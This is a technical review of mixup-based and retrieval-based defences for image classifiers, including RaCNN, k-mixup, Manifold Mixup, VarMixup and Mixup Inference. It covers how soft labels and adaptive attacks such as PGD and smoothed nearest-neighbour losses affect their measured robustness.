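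The experiments with L-BFGS and the Boundary attack used only 200 ImageNet images because these attacks take a lot of computation. Across all experiments, RaCNN held up best against the Boundary attack, the only one that relies solely on the network's decisions. The researchers conclude that RaCNN might suit a cloud service, where outsiders can't inspect the network.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD

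Zhao and Cho consider the Carlini-Wagner attack the strongest of the seven. They ran it as a direct attack on the version of RaCNN with ten neighbours and local mixup. It defeated the plain network and compromised RaCNN on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although RaCNN still did better than the plain network.

Choosing the ten neighbours at random from a longer list greatly improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On ImageNet, this randomisation became less effective as the attack grew stronger. The attack's κ setting controls how clearly the wrong class must beat the others. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Zhao and Cho used only κ = 0, which lets the attack stop just past the decision boundary, where a slightly different set of neighbours might be enough to restore the correct class. They also tried κ = 10 on ImageNet, so the gain on the smaller datasets may be partly due to the lower κ.

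Their implementation also used one fixed group of settings to save computation, while the software for most of the other attacks searched over many. They warn that this may make it unfair to compare the strength of attacks from different libraries.

The comparison of RaCNN with other defences used PGD attacks whose L2 size was at most 6% of the image's. For a uniformly mid-grey picture, that allows a typical change of about 7.7 levels per pixel on the 0–255 scale.

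| Defence | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Crop ensembling | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Image quilting | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Total variation minimisation | 60.9% | 32.5% |
| RaCNN with randomisation | 60.1% | 28.4% |
| RaCNN | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 52.8% | 24.5% |

The paper doesn't name this dataset, but it is almost certainly ImageNet with only the network's top answer counted, a stricter measure than in the other ImageNet results. It can't be CIFAR-10 or SVHN, because the plain network scores 85.15% and 95.48% on their clean images. Crop ensembling, total variation minimisation and image quilting come from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which tested them on ImageNet classifiers. It reports that total variation minimisation and quilting let the network classify 30–40% of attacked images correctly, which matches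 the table.

RaCNN is clearly better than no defence but much worse than crop ensembling, which classifies several crops of an image and combines the predictions. Crop ensembling is itself a weak benchmark, since *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had described a way to bypass cropping the year before.

Of these defences, image quilting is the most similar to RaCNN. It rebuilds the input from small patches of clean images, so its classifier works with stored material instead of the original, as RaCNN's does. It loses only 4.4 points under attack, compared with 34.3 for RaCNN, but it misclassifies 60% of clean images. RaCNN loses 9.3 points on clean images, which is closer to the loss from crop ensembling.

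### Nobody searched the manifold

None of these tests targeted on-manifold adversarial examples. All seven attacks change pixels without constraining the result to the data manifold. L-BFGS does keep the image inside a box defined by the training examples, but that box also contains many images of static. Zhao and Cho therefore argued for their central claim, that local mixup deals with errors on the manifold, but did not test it.

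Local mixup lowered the error on clean test data in all four comparisons. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10 with five neighbours, from 27.4% to 24.4%. This is some indirect evidence that local mixup removes on-manifold errors, if Stutz and colleagues are right that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation.

By the same reasoning, though, RaCNN as a whole probably makes more on-manifold errors than the network it replaces. Its best test error on CIFAR-10 was 19.2%, compared with 14.9% for the plain network. Local mixup recovers only part of the accuracy lost through retrieval.

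A direct test would have been fairly simple, because RaCNN already approximates the manifold with the hull of an image's neighbours. For each test image, one could search that hull for a blend that the classifier g gets wrong. The search needs no generative model and, with ten neighbours, covers only nine independent weights. An attack on the latent codes of a generative model, like the one by Stutz and colleagues, would then show whether the protection extends beyond the hull.

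No later study appears to have run either test on local mixup. *Manifold attack* (2020) comes closest to the first, though it uses ordinary mixup. It searches for the mixing weights that give the highest loss and trains a network on those blends, whereas local mixup chooses the weights at random. On ImageNet, the better of two versions misclassified 63.62% of adversarial examples and 32.57% of test images. But the method uses its search for training, so its results don't show how many high-loss blends would remain in a network trained with local mixup.

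### k-mixup

Zhao and Cho compared local mixup with no mixup but never with ordinary mixup, so their experiments can't show whether it matters that the mixed examples are neighbours. Greenewald and colleagues did compare a similar method, k-mixup, with ordinary mixup. K-mixup mixes pixels and needs no retrieval engine.

k-mixup pairs off the images in two random groups of k. If xᵢ is an image in one group and z_σ(i) its partner in the other, the method chooses the pairing σ that minimises

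(1/k) Σ ‖xᵢ − z_σ(i)‖²

This is a small case of optimal transport, the problem of moving one collection of points onto another with the least total movement. Two groups of 16 images allow about 21 trillion pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. On CIFAR-10 with k = 32, k-mixup adds about one second to each pass through the training data, which otherwise takes more than 30 seconds.

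k-mixup differs from nearest-neighbour mixing because it gives every image exactly one partner. Suppose one group contains two cats at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the other contains a cat at 0.5 and a dog at 5. The nearest neighbour of both cats in the first group is the cat at 0.5, so nearest-neighbour mixing would never use the dog. k-mixup must pair the dog with one of them, and it chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. The total is 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 if the dog is paired with the cat at 1, and 25.25 if it is paired with the cat at 0. So k-mixup mixes the dog with the nearer cat, which trains the classifier on the gap between the classes.

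Greenewald and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbour mixing with k = 16 on CIFAR-10. Its error on clean images, averaged over 20 runs, was 0.09 percentage points higher than ordinary mixup's. They attribute this to the lack of blends between classes. The error was 4.02% for k-mixup with k = 16, 4.18% for ordinary mixup and 5.6% without mixup.

They tested k-mixup's robustness with white-box FGSM. The errors on CIFAR-10 were:

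| k | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mixup) | 31.07% | 36.72% | 48.55% | 74.78% |
| 2 | 29.89% | 34.34% | 43.78% | 72.22% |
| 4 | 30.59% | 34.94% | 43.94% | 71.20% |
| 8 | 30.31% | 34.50% | 43.51% | 70.18% |
| 16 | 29.57% | 33.80% | 43.32% | 68.66% |

k-mixup had a lower error than ordinary mixup at all four sizes, by up to 6.1 points. But at 8/255, k = 2 already gives 4.8 of the 5.2 points that k = 16 gives. With k = 2, the method only chooses the better of two random pairings, so partners are not yet close in any strong sense. If locality caused the improvement, one might expect more of it to come from the larger values of k.

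The 2021 preprint gives a different picture. There, k = 2 was the best setting at 8/255, and the gain over ordinary mixup shrank as the groups grew:

| k | Error at 8/255, preprint | Error at 8/255, published version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.39% | 48.55% |
| 2 | 42.75% | 43.78% |
| 4 | 45.20% | 43.94% |
| 8 | 49.68% | 43.51% |

This may be due to a difference in α, the parameter that controls how evenly mixup blends two images. In the preprint, Greenewald and colleagues compared different values of k at the same α. Larger groups give images closer partners, so the blends stayed closer to the original images as k increased. In the published version, they generally raised α along with k, which made the blends more even and kept their average distance from the originals constant.

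If they did this in the FGSM test too, the benefit of larger groups shrank when the blends moved less and persisted when they moved as far as before. That would fit the theoretical argument that mixup's protection depends on distance. But the results are hard to compare, because the errors differ by almost three points even at k = 1, where the method is the same.

All of these networks are fragile. With ordinary mixup, an FGSM attack of half a brightness level raised the error from about 4% to 20.63%. Greenewald and colleagues left out PGD because it is so strong that any improvement would seem less relevant in practice, and because they doubted that it realistically models the data shifts that interested them. When Yang and colleagues attacked mixup networks with PGD at 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to only 2%, so an FGSM error of 43% is a poor guide to how a network would perform against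 a determined attacker.

k-mixup also helped against random noise, which takes images off the manifold. With noise of standard deviation 14/255 and α = 10, the error was 21.61% for k = 16 and 25.90% for ordinary mixup, compared with 37.93% without mixup. On clean CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, k-mixup improved on ordinary mixup by only 0.16 points. If its main effect were to remove on-manifold errors, the clean test error should have fallen further. The results fit better with Guo and colleagues' view that mixup works mostly by constraining the classifier outside the manifold.

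## Mixing in hidden layers and latent spaces, and what soft labels explain

Local mixup stays close to the data manifold by mixing only neighbours. Other methods mix random pairs of images in a hidden layer of the classifier or the latent space of a generative model, where a straight line between two distant images might still follow the manifold. Some networks trained this way are far more accurate under FGSM, but the methods add little accuracy under PGD. Much of the FGSM gain may come from soft labels rather than the mixed images. *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that soft labels without any mixing gave most of the gain that mixup gave.

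### Why the space matters

Averaging the angles of two tilted digits gives a digit at the angle in between, unlike averaging their pixels. In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) measured how much this difference can matter. They drew the digits 1 and 7 with a program, tilted them by at least 50 degrees to one side or the other, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Then they tested the classifiers on digits tilted by at most 30 degrees.

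Ordinary training reached 63% accuracy on these digits, and mixing pixels reached 66%. Mixing the program's settings reached 99%, because a 7 tilted far left and a 7 tilted far right then blend into an upright 7.

Nobody has such settings for photographs, so every practical method has to learn a substitute. Verma and colleagues present the experiment as an idealised case, not as a measure of how their method performs.

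### Manifold Mixup

Manifold Mixup uses the classifier's hidden layers as the substitute. One training step works like this:

1. Pick a layer at random from a list of eligible layers, which may include the input.
2. Run two random batches of training images through the network up to that layer.
3. Average the two sets of features with a random weight λ, and average the labels with the same weight.
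4. Run the mixed features through the rest of the network.
5. Compute the loss and update the whole network, including the layers before the mix.

If the input is the only eligible layer, this is ordinary mixup. Verma and colleagues allowed mixing at the input and after each of the first two blocks of layers in an 18-layer residual network, a common design for image classification.

They argue that deep features are often low-dimensional and easy to separate with straight boundaries, so a line between two feature vectors should pass through meaningful points. Word vectors behave similarly, in that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

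#### Flattening

The update in step 5 lets the network rearrange its features. For instance, a blend of one red and one blue example might land on a point with the label 50% blue, while a blend of another red and blue pair lands on the same point with the label 95% blue. Ordinary mixup blends fixed pixels, so the network has to predict something between the two labels. With Manifold Mixup, it can move the features until the two blends land on different points.

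The conflicts disappear if the features of each class vary only in directions that don't point towards other classes. Verma and colleagues prove a version of this for a network flexible enough to fit anything. If the mixed layer has h units and there are d classes, the loss can reach zero once h is at least d − 1, and the features of each class then lie in a subspace of h − d + 1 dimensions. With ten classes, that subspace has three dimensions if the layer has 12 units, but 247 if it has 256, the size of RaCNN's features on CIFAR-10. The theorem by itself therefore restricts the features of wide layers very little.

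Manifold Mixup also flattened features on MNIST, as measured by singular values, which describe how widely the features of a class spread in each direction. The values other than the largest summed to 78.67 with ordinary training, 66.89 with mixup and 40.98 with Manifold Mixup.

Flatter features would also help local mixup, because the convex hull of a few neighbours would lie closer to the manifold. But Verma and colleagues point out that Zhao and Cho do not backpropagate through the layers before the mix, so local mixup can't itself flatten the features.

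Their results suggest that the omission reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network had a clean test error of 4.83% without mixing, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with Manifold Mixup. Blocking the gradients at the mixed layer raised the Manifold Mixup error to 4.33%. The choice of layer also mattered in a separate set of longer runs. Mixing only after the second block gave 95.19% accuracy, no better than the 95.27% without mixing, while mixing at the input and after both blocks gave 97.23%. RaCNN also mixes at only one late layer, but it mixes neighbours, whereas these networks mixed random pairs.

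Verma and colleagues want Manifold Mixup to make the network unsure at points between classes, most of which they describe as off the data manifold. Despite its name, the method does not try to keep its blends on the manifold. The reasoning behind it is closer to Guo and colleagues' than to Zhao and Cho's.

### Mixing latent codes

Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *VarMixup*, use a separate generative model. They train a variational autoencoder on the images, encode two training images, average the codes and decode the result:

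x̃ = dec(λ · enc(xᵢ) + (1 − λ) · enc(xⱼ))

The label is the usual weighted average of the two labels. The classifier then trains on x̃, which is an ordinary image.

Mixing is done in a latent space because the space "unfolds" the manifold. If the codes of real images fill a simple region without holes, the codes between them should also decode to plausible images. A standard variational autoencoder pushes the code of every image towards the same normal distribution, which can leave the codes with little information about their images. Mangla and colleagues therefore chose a variant that only requires the codes of all images together to follow that distribution.

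Following the manifold more closely can cause manifold intrusion, where a mixed example's label contradicts a real example. If the latent code halfway between a cat and a truck decodes to a convincing frog, VarMixup labels the frog half cat and half truck. A pixel blend of a cat and a truck is less likely to cause this conflict because it doesn't look like a frog or any other real object.

Mangla and colleagues designed VarMixup to interpolate along the manifold, but their own measurements also cast doubt on whether it does. They found that VarMixup's blends had a larger Fréchet inception distance from the training images than mixup's did. They conclude that VarMixup adds more off-manifold images, and they believe this is the main reason for its robustness.

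Blurred output from the decoder could also explain the larger distance, but blur alone does not protect a network. When Mangla and colleagues trained on decoded images without mixing them, the network was only 0.12% accurate under PGD on CIFAR-10.

*Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (2023) introduces latent representation mixup, or LarepMixup, which combines codes in two ways. Convex mixing averages them, as VarMixup does. Binary mask mixing copies each number from one code or the other. For the codes (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.0, 0.9), an equal average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.7), while a mask might take the first and last numbers from the first code and the middle one from the second, giving (0.2, 0.0, 0.5). LarepMixup is designed to use codes in which different numbers control different properties of the image, so a mask could combine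 the shape of one object with the colours of another. The classifier then trains on the resulting images with soft labels.

The LarepMixup experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They included on-manifold attacks, which, according to the abstract, mixup researchers had almost entirely ignored. That makes LarepMixup more relevant to Zhao and Cho's claim than VarMixup or Manifold Mixup. But the abstract gives no accuracy figures and describes the robustness only as competitive with leading mixup methods, so it does not claim that mixing along the manifold works better than mixing pixels.

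### One step and many steps

Zhang and colleagues had already found in the original 2017 mixup paper that mixup helped against FGSM, but that neither mixup nor ordinary training gave any real protection against the stronger white-box iterated FGSM.

Manifold Mixup repeated the pattern a year later. These are the accuracies that Verma and colleagues report under white-box FGSM:

| Dataset | No mixing | Mixup | Manifold Mixup | PGD adversarial training |
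|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.32% | 71.51% | 77.50% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 40.7% | 44.96% | – |
| SVHN | 21.49% | 56.98% | 65.91% | 72.80% |

Testing with FGSM alone would give the wrong ranking of these defences. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, both kinds of mixing appear to beat adversarial training by a wide margin, but Verma and colleagues found that Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD, the attack that adversarial training is designed to withstand. Differences between the networks may also account for some of the FGSM gap, since the adversarial training results in the last column come from earlier work by Mądry and colleagues.

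Verma and colleagues had not expected Manifold Mixup to give general robustness, because it trains the network only in the directions that lead from one example to another, and an attacker can choose any direction. They hypothesised that some of the directions it covers overlap with those that attacks use, which would force an attacker to search more widely. PGD can do this, and the theorem by Zhang, Deng and colleagues doesn't cover PGD either.

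To check for gradient masking, Verma and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the size of the change to the image. Accuracy fell to 1% with mixup and 0% with Manifold Mixup, which they take as evidence that masking was not the main cause of their results. This rules out the worst case, in which gradients don't help an attacker, but it doesn't show that a single gradient is a good guide close to the original image. A large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD suggests that it is not.

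#### PGD results for all three kinds of mixing

Mangla and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255:

| Dataset | No mixing | Mixup | Manifold Mixup | VarMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.24% | 10.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 0.36% | 1.87% | 0.82% |
| SVHN | 0.45% | 4.28% | 11.55% | 2.59% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The VarMixup figures for the two CIFAR datasets come from an autoencoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. By comparison, PGD adversarial training kept 47.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

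Mangla and colleagues conclude that a latent space is better than hidden layers for this purpose. The table supports that only on CIFAR-10; Manifold Mixup did better on the other three datasets. On SVHN, VarMixup was also worse than ordinary mixup. Even the low accuracies under attack may be overestimates, because each PGD step was 8/255, the full perturbation limit. Steps that large tend to jump from one edge of the permitted range to the other and can miss weak points in between.

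VarMixup's best-known result is much higher, at 66.84% on CIFAR-10. But that version also mixes each test image with others before classifying it, as Mixup Inference does, and the attacker did not know this.

VarMixup made the network more linear. Mangla and colleagues used Qin and colleagues' measure of deviation from a straight-line prediction, and found about half as much deviation with VarMixup as with ordinary mixup. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose by less than three points. Halving the deviation is a small change, since it varied roughly a hundredfold among Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

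### Taking away the soft labels

Mixing changes two things at once, the images and the labels. Wang and colleagues tried to separate them. They trained a wide 34-layer residual network, WRN-34-10, with ten existing augmentation methods and with one of their own, which adds perturbations from a separately trained network. For ordinary mixup, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
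|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No augmentation | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% | 1.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 90.85% | 21.43% | 6.22% | 11.38% |
| SVHN | No augmentation | 95.99% | 38.78% | 9.78% | 32.96% |
| SVHN | Mixup | 95.41% | 53.64% | 1.36% | 23.07% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup helped against all three attacks, though least against PGD. On SVHN, it added 15 points under FGSM but made the network worse under PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The SVHN results fit a defence that only interferes with a single gradient step better than one that makes the network generally more robust.

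They then repeated the FGSM test on CIFAR-10 with and without soft labels:

| Augmentation | Without soft labels | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 16.67% |
| Mixup | 3.91% | 21.14% |
| Random erasing | 5.59% | 41.56% |
| RandAugment | 6.37% | 43.48% |
| AugMix | 3.75% | 44.15% |

Random erasing covers part of each image, RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard transformations, and AugMix blends several altered versions of a single image.

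Without soft labels, mixup did slightly worse than no augmentation. Soft labels alone, with unmixed images, gave about 12 of the 16.5 points that mixup gained in total, so blending the images added at most a few points. Random erasing with soft labels did about twice as well as mixup under this attack. It is unclear which single label a blend received in the run without soft labels. If a blend of 55% cat and 45% dog was labelled entirely cat, some of mixup's poor result would come from bad labels rather than the lack of soft ones.

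CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, is a partial exception. It kept 14.52% without soft labels, so something other than the labels seems to contribute.

### How a soft label can spoil a single step

Wang and colleagues say that soft labels smooth the decision boundary. The formula for the gradient suggests a more specific reason why FGSM suffers.

Let zⱼ be the network's score for class j and pⱼ the probability it gives that class. When an attacker increases the loss for the true class y, the gradient is

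∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pⱼ ∇zⱼ, summed over the wrong classes

The attack lowers the score of the true class and raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network already gives it. Given an image of a cat, a network trained on hard labels may assign nearly all the remaining probability to "dog". The gradient then points mainly towards "dog", and one large step in that direction often succeeds.

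Now suppose training used soft labels with 90% on the true class and the other 10% spread evenly over nine wrong ones. If the network matches these labels, the gradient gives the nine wrong classes equal weight. It therefore combines nine directions, and no single wrong class gains much from one step. Mixup with random partners has a similar effect because, over many blends, a cat image is mixed with images from all the other classes.

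PGD soon recovers the direction that the soft labels hid, because it recomputes the gradient at each step. If its first few small steps raise the score for "dog" by 2 relative to the other wrong classes, "dog" becomes about 7.4 times as probable as each of them. Its share of the push rises from 11% to 48%, and the following steps concentrate on it.

Soft labels also limit how far the true class's score rises above the others. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it. With the 90% label, the loss is lowest when the gap is the logarithm of 0.9/0.011, or about 4.4. A smaller gap allows gentler slopes, which help against an attack, but the gap is also easier to close. The distance an attacker must cover is roughly the gap divided by the slope, so shrinking both in proportion leaves it unchanged.

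### How far to trust these numbers

*The Power of Many* is a preprint, and some of its figures are inconsistent. Mixup's accuracy under FGSM is 21.43% in the main comparison and 21.14% in the soft-label test. CutMix with soft labels has the same clean and FGSM figures as mixup in the soft-label test, probably because of a copying error, since the main comparison gives different figures for CutMix. The best configuration of Wang and colleagues' own method has 48.83% accuracy under PGD in one place and 51.17% in another. These discrepancies don't change the comparison between mixup with and without soft labels.

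The attacks used by Wang and colleagues are a more serious concern. PGD can take the same kind of step as FGSM and then improve on it, so at the same perturbation limit it should do at least as much damage. Yet on CIFAR-100, every network in the comparison was more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. With Mixup, for example, accuracy was 15.15% under PGD and 7.53% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 68.00% accuracy under PGD and 48.95% under FGSM. An 18-layer network without their defence had 20.93% accuracy under PGD, whereas Mangla and colleagues reduced an undefended network to zero. Either PGD ran with a smaller limit than FGSM or it was badly tuned. Wang and colleagues don't state the limit they used for testing.

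This also makes one of the more surprising results hard to interpret. With random erasing, soft labels appear to raise accuracy under PGD from 0.80% to 19.18%, which would mean that they help against multi-step attacks as well as single-step ones. A well-tuned attack might remove most of that gain.

Mixup's results on CIFAR-10 vary less across studies under PGD than under FGSM. Under FGSM, Verma and colleagues reported 71.5% accuracy, Greenewald and colleagues about 51% at 8/255, and Wang and colleagues 21%. Under PGD, Mangla and colleagues reported 7.5%, Wang and colleagues 6.2%, and Yang and colleagues 2.0%. Differences in networks, training and perturbation limits probably explain much of the spread under FGSM, but none of the mixup networks in these studies withstood PGD.

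Results also vary with the other augmentation a network receives. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Hamid Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues studied how the probability and combination of augmentations affect robustness. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, methods such as AugMix can reduce robustness when used alone and improve it only when combined with classic changes such as flipping and cropping. Wang and colleagues suggest that blending may spread patterns that predict the label well but break under small changes, while moving or cropping an object forces the network to learn more robust ones.

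Their own experiments also favour combinations. Random erasing with AugMix kept 33.58% under PGD, compared with 19.18% for random erasing alone. A mixing method can therefore look protective or harmful depending on what it is combined with, and two methods are comparable only if the rest of the training is the same.

### What this implies for local mixup

Wang and colleagues did not test local mixup, so we can only infer how much it benefits from soft labels. If retrieval works well, the neighbours in most lists share a class and their mixture has a hard label, so local mixup should benefit much less from soft labels than random mixup does. Better features would reduce the benefit further. When Verma and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, Manifold Mixup's features cut the error from 6.09% to 5.16%, so neighbours in that space would share a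 class more often.

Even when the neighbours belong to different classes, the label gives weight only to those classes. If the neighbours are four cats and a dog, the label is split between "cat" and "dog" and gives no weight to the other eight classes. The network learns that "dog" is the most likely alternative, and an attacker's gradient still points towards "dog".

Two results are consistent with this inference. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing only images with the same label did not produce mixup's performance gains. AugMix, which blends versions of one image and so never mixes classes, had 3.75% accuracy under FGSM until Wang and colleagues added soft labels. Without soft labels, its accuracy under PGD was 4.75%, compared with 0.43% for no augmentation, but neither network was robust.

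In Zhao and Cho's tests, local mixup improved robustness more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, although house numbers are easier to classify and their neighbours probably share a class more often. If soft labels were responsible, CIFAR-10 should have gained more. However, the attacker computed gradients on a separate classifier trained without local mixup, so soft labels in RaCNN could not have misdirected the attack. The gain on SVHN must have another cause, perhaps that the final classifier had learned to handle more of each hull.

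Soft labels could matter in the direct attack, where the attacker uses RaCNN's gradients. Training RaCNN with evenly smoothed labels and no mixing would show how much of any gain against this attack comes from the labels.

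## Adaptive attacks on defences that mix or retrieve examples

None of Zhao and Cho's attacks followed gradients through the whole of RaCNN. Similar defences have looked robust until someone attacked the whole system. Mixup Inference blends each test image with other images before classifying it. Its designers measured about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, close to the network's accuracy without blending. Deep kNN, which classifies an image by its nearest neighbours, kept 88.9% accuracy under its designers' adaptive attack, but Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) reduced this to 17.4% in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*.

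### What a fair test requires

An attack should account for every step the defence applies to an image. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined compresses each image by keeping only the largest terms of a frequency transform, to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers had not tested it against an attacker who knew about the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in their gradient calculations, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the network, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

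The attacker also needs a loss that rises only when the attack improves. Another defence has a detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Its designers tried to fool the classifier and every detector at once, although only the predicted class's detector affects the result. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, attacked the classifier together with that class's detector, and kept the best result. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

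If a defence makes random choices, the attacker should average the gradient over them at every step. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. PGD with a smooth approximation of this process reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%.

Some defences have no useful gradient at any single point. k-Winners Take All sets all but the k largest values in each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by comparing the outputs for 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image. Using this estimate in an attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. RaCNN's output can also jump when a small change swaps one retrieved neighbour for another.

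Even a suitable attack can fail if it stops too early. Against a group of networks trained to make different predictions, tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, reduced accuracy to zero.

Testing a defence at an L-infinity limit of 0.5 can expose a failed attack, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess. One of the thirteen defences had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that limit, which Tramèr and colleagues call a telltale sign of gradient masking.

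### Mixup Inference

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, argued that mixup leaves a useful property idle. If training has made a network respond linearly to blends, one can also blend images at test time. For an input x, their method draws a clean image s, computes

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)s

and classifies x̃. It repeats this 30 times with different images and averages the predictions.

Suppose the input is a clean image x₀ plus an adversarial perturbation δ. The blend is then

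x̃ = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)s] + λδ

With λ = 0.6, a change of eight brightness levels shrinks to 4.8. The perturbation also ends up on a blend of two images, although the attacker designed it for x₀ alone. Pang and colleagues expected both effects to weaken the attack.

The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked draws s from classes other than the one the network predicts for x. If an attacker makes a cat look like a dog to the network, the partners come from the nine classes other than "dog", including "cat". A perfectly linear network would on average give "cat" 60% from the input and another 4.4% from the partners, while "dog" would get only what the weakened perturbation can still add. The score for a clean cat image would drop from 100% to 60%, because its partners never include cats.

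Pang and colleagues first tested the method against an attacker who didn't know about it. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and PGD with a limit of 8/255:

| Network | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 93.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixup, with Mixup Inference | 83.9% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training, with Mixup Inference | 84.2% | 64.5% | 63.3% |

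Interpolated adversarial training combines mixup with adversarial training. In both comparisons, blending inputs at test time appears to add about 20 percentage points of accuracy under ten-step PGD. The linearity that mixup training encourages also seems to matter, since Mixup Inference reached only 7.4% accuracy on a network trained without mixup.

#### Averaging the wrong thing

Pang and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack. Their appendix gives a sound method, averaging the gradient over many partners at each step. But Tramèr and colleagues read the released code and found that it averaged finished adversarial examples instead. In their main text, Pang and colleagues describe this averaging as a way to handle perturbations that are clipped differently depending on the partner.

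Averaging the gradients across partners and averaging the results of separate attacks can move a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that brightening a pixel changes the loss at rates of +5, −1 and −1 with three different partners. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. If the attacker instead runs a separate attack for each partner, the first may brighten the pixel by the full eight levels and the other two may darken it by eight. Averaging the three results darkens the pixel by about 2.7 levels, which is the wrong direction and only a third of the permitted change.

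This attack reduced the strongest network's accuracy to about 57%, compared with 63.4% for the attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a warning, since an attack designed to break a defence should do much better than one that ignores it.

Their own attack was standard PGD with 50 steps of size 1/255. At each step, they drew new partners for the blending and averaged the gradients computed through it. This attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower it further, but the blending made such runs computationally demanding.

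They compare this with 42.5% for the same network without Mixup Inference. However, Pang and colleagues report that figure for 200 steps, and they report 43.5% for 50 steps. With the number of steps matched, blending at test time raises accuracy under attack by about 0.4 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points. Almost all the remaining robustness comes from adversarial training.

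VarMixup also got its 66.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by blending at test time against an attacker who didn't know about the blending, so that accuracy would probably drop under an adaptive attack too.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

Deep kNN, by Papernot and McDaniel, looks up an image's 75 nearest training examples at each layer of a network and adds up their votes. The votes change abruptly, so they have no useful gradient. To attack it, Papernot and McDaniel took one image from a wrong class and made the input's first-layer features resemble that image's, assuming that the features in later layers would then become similar too.

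Sitawarin and Wagner found this goal needlessly strict, because the attacker needs enough wrong votes, not a close match to one particular image. A stored example votes if its distance from the input is below η, the distance to the k-th neighbour. They replaced this yes-or-no rule with σ, a smooth S-shaped curve, and minimised

Σ wᵢ · σ(‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖ − η)

Here each xᵢ is a stored example, and wᵢ is 1 if it belongs to the target class and −1 otherwise. Lowering the sum moves the input towards examples of the target class until they are among the nearest neighbours that vote on its class. For Deep kNN, the attack uses distances between features and adds up the sums from the layers.

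On MNIST, Deep kNN classified 98.83% of clean images correctly. The smooth attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, and to 0% with a limit of 0.3. A few of the altered digits might also look different to a person, such as a 4 whose top had closed so that it resembled a 9, but this can hardly explain why accuracy was 71 points lower than under the earlier attack.

Deep kNN also produces a credibility score, which should be low for adversarial examples. Rejecting every image with a score below 0.1 would have cut accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%. It would still have let through 28% of the adversarial examples made with the 0.2 limit, even though Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise the score.

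#### When the attackers became defenders

Three months later, the same pair proposed a nearest-neighbour defence of their own. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, replaced a network's final layer with a vote among the 75 nearest training examples in feature space. They tried it on several networks, including two trained with mixup, and measured the average L2 change needed to fool each one on MNIST:

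| Training | Without neighbour vote | With neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| Mixup | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| Manifold Mixup | 0.97 | 2.23 |

Both kinds of mixup made the network easier to fool without the vote, but made little difference with it. This is one of the few direct tests of mixing combined with retrieval, although it mixed random pairs rather than neighbours.

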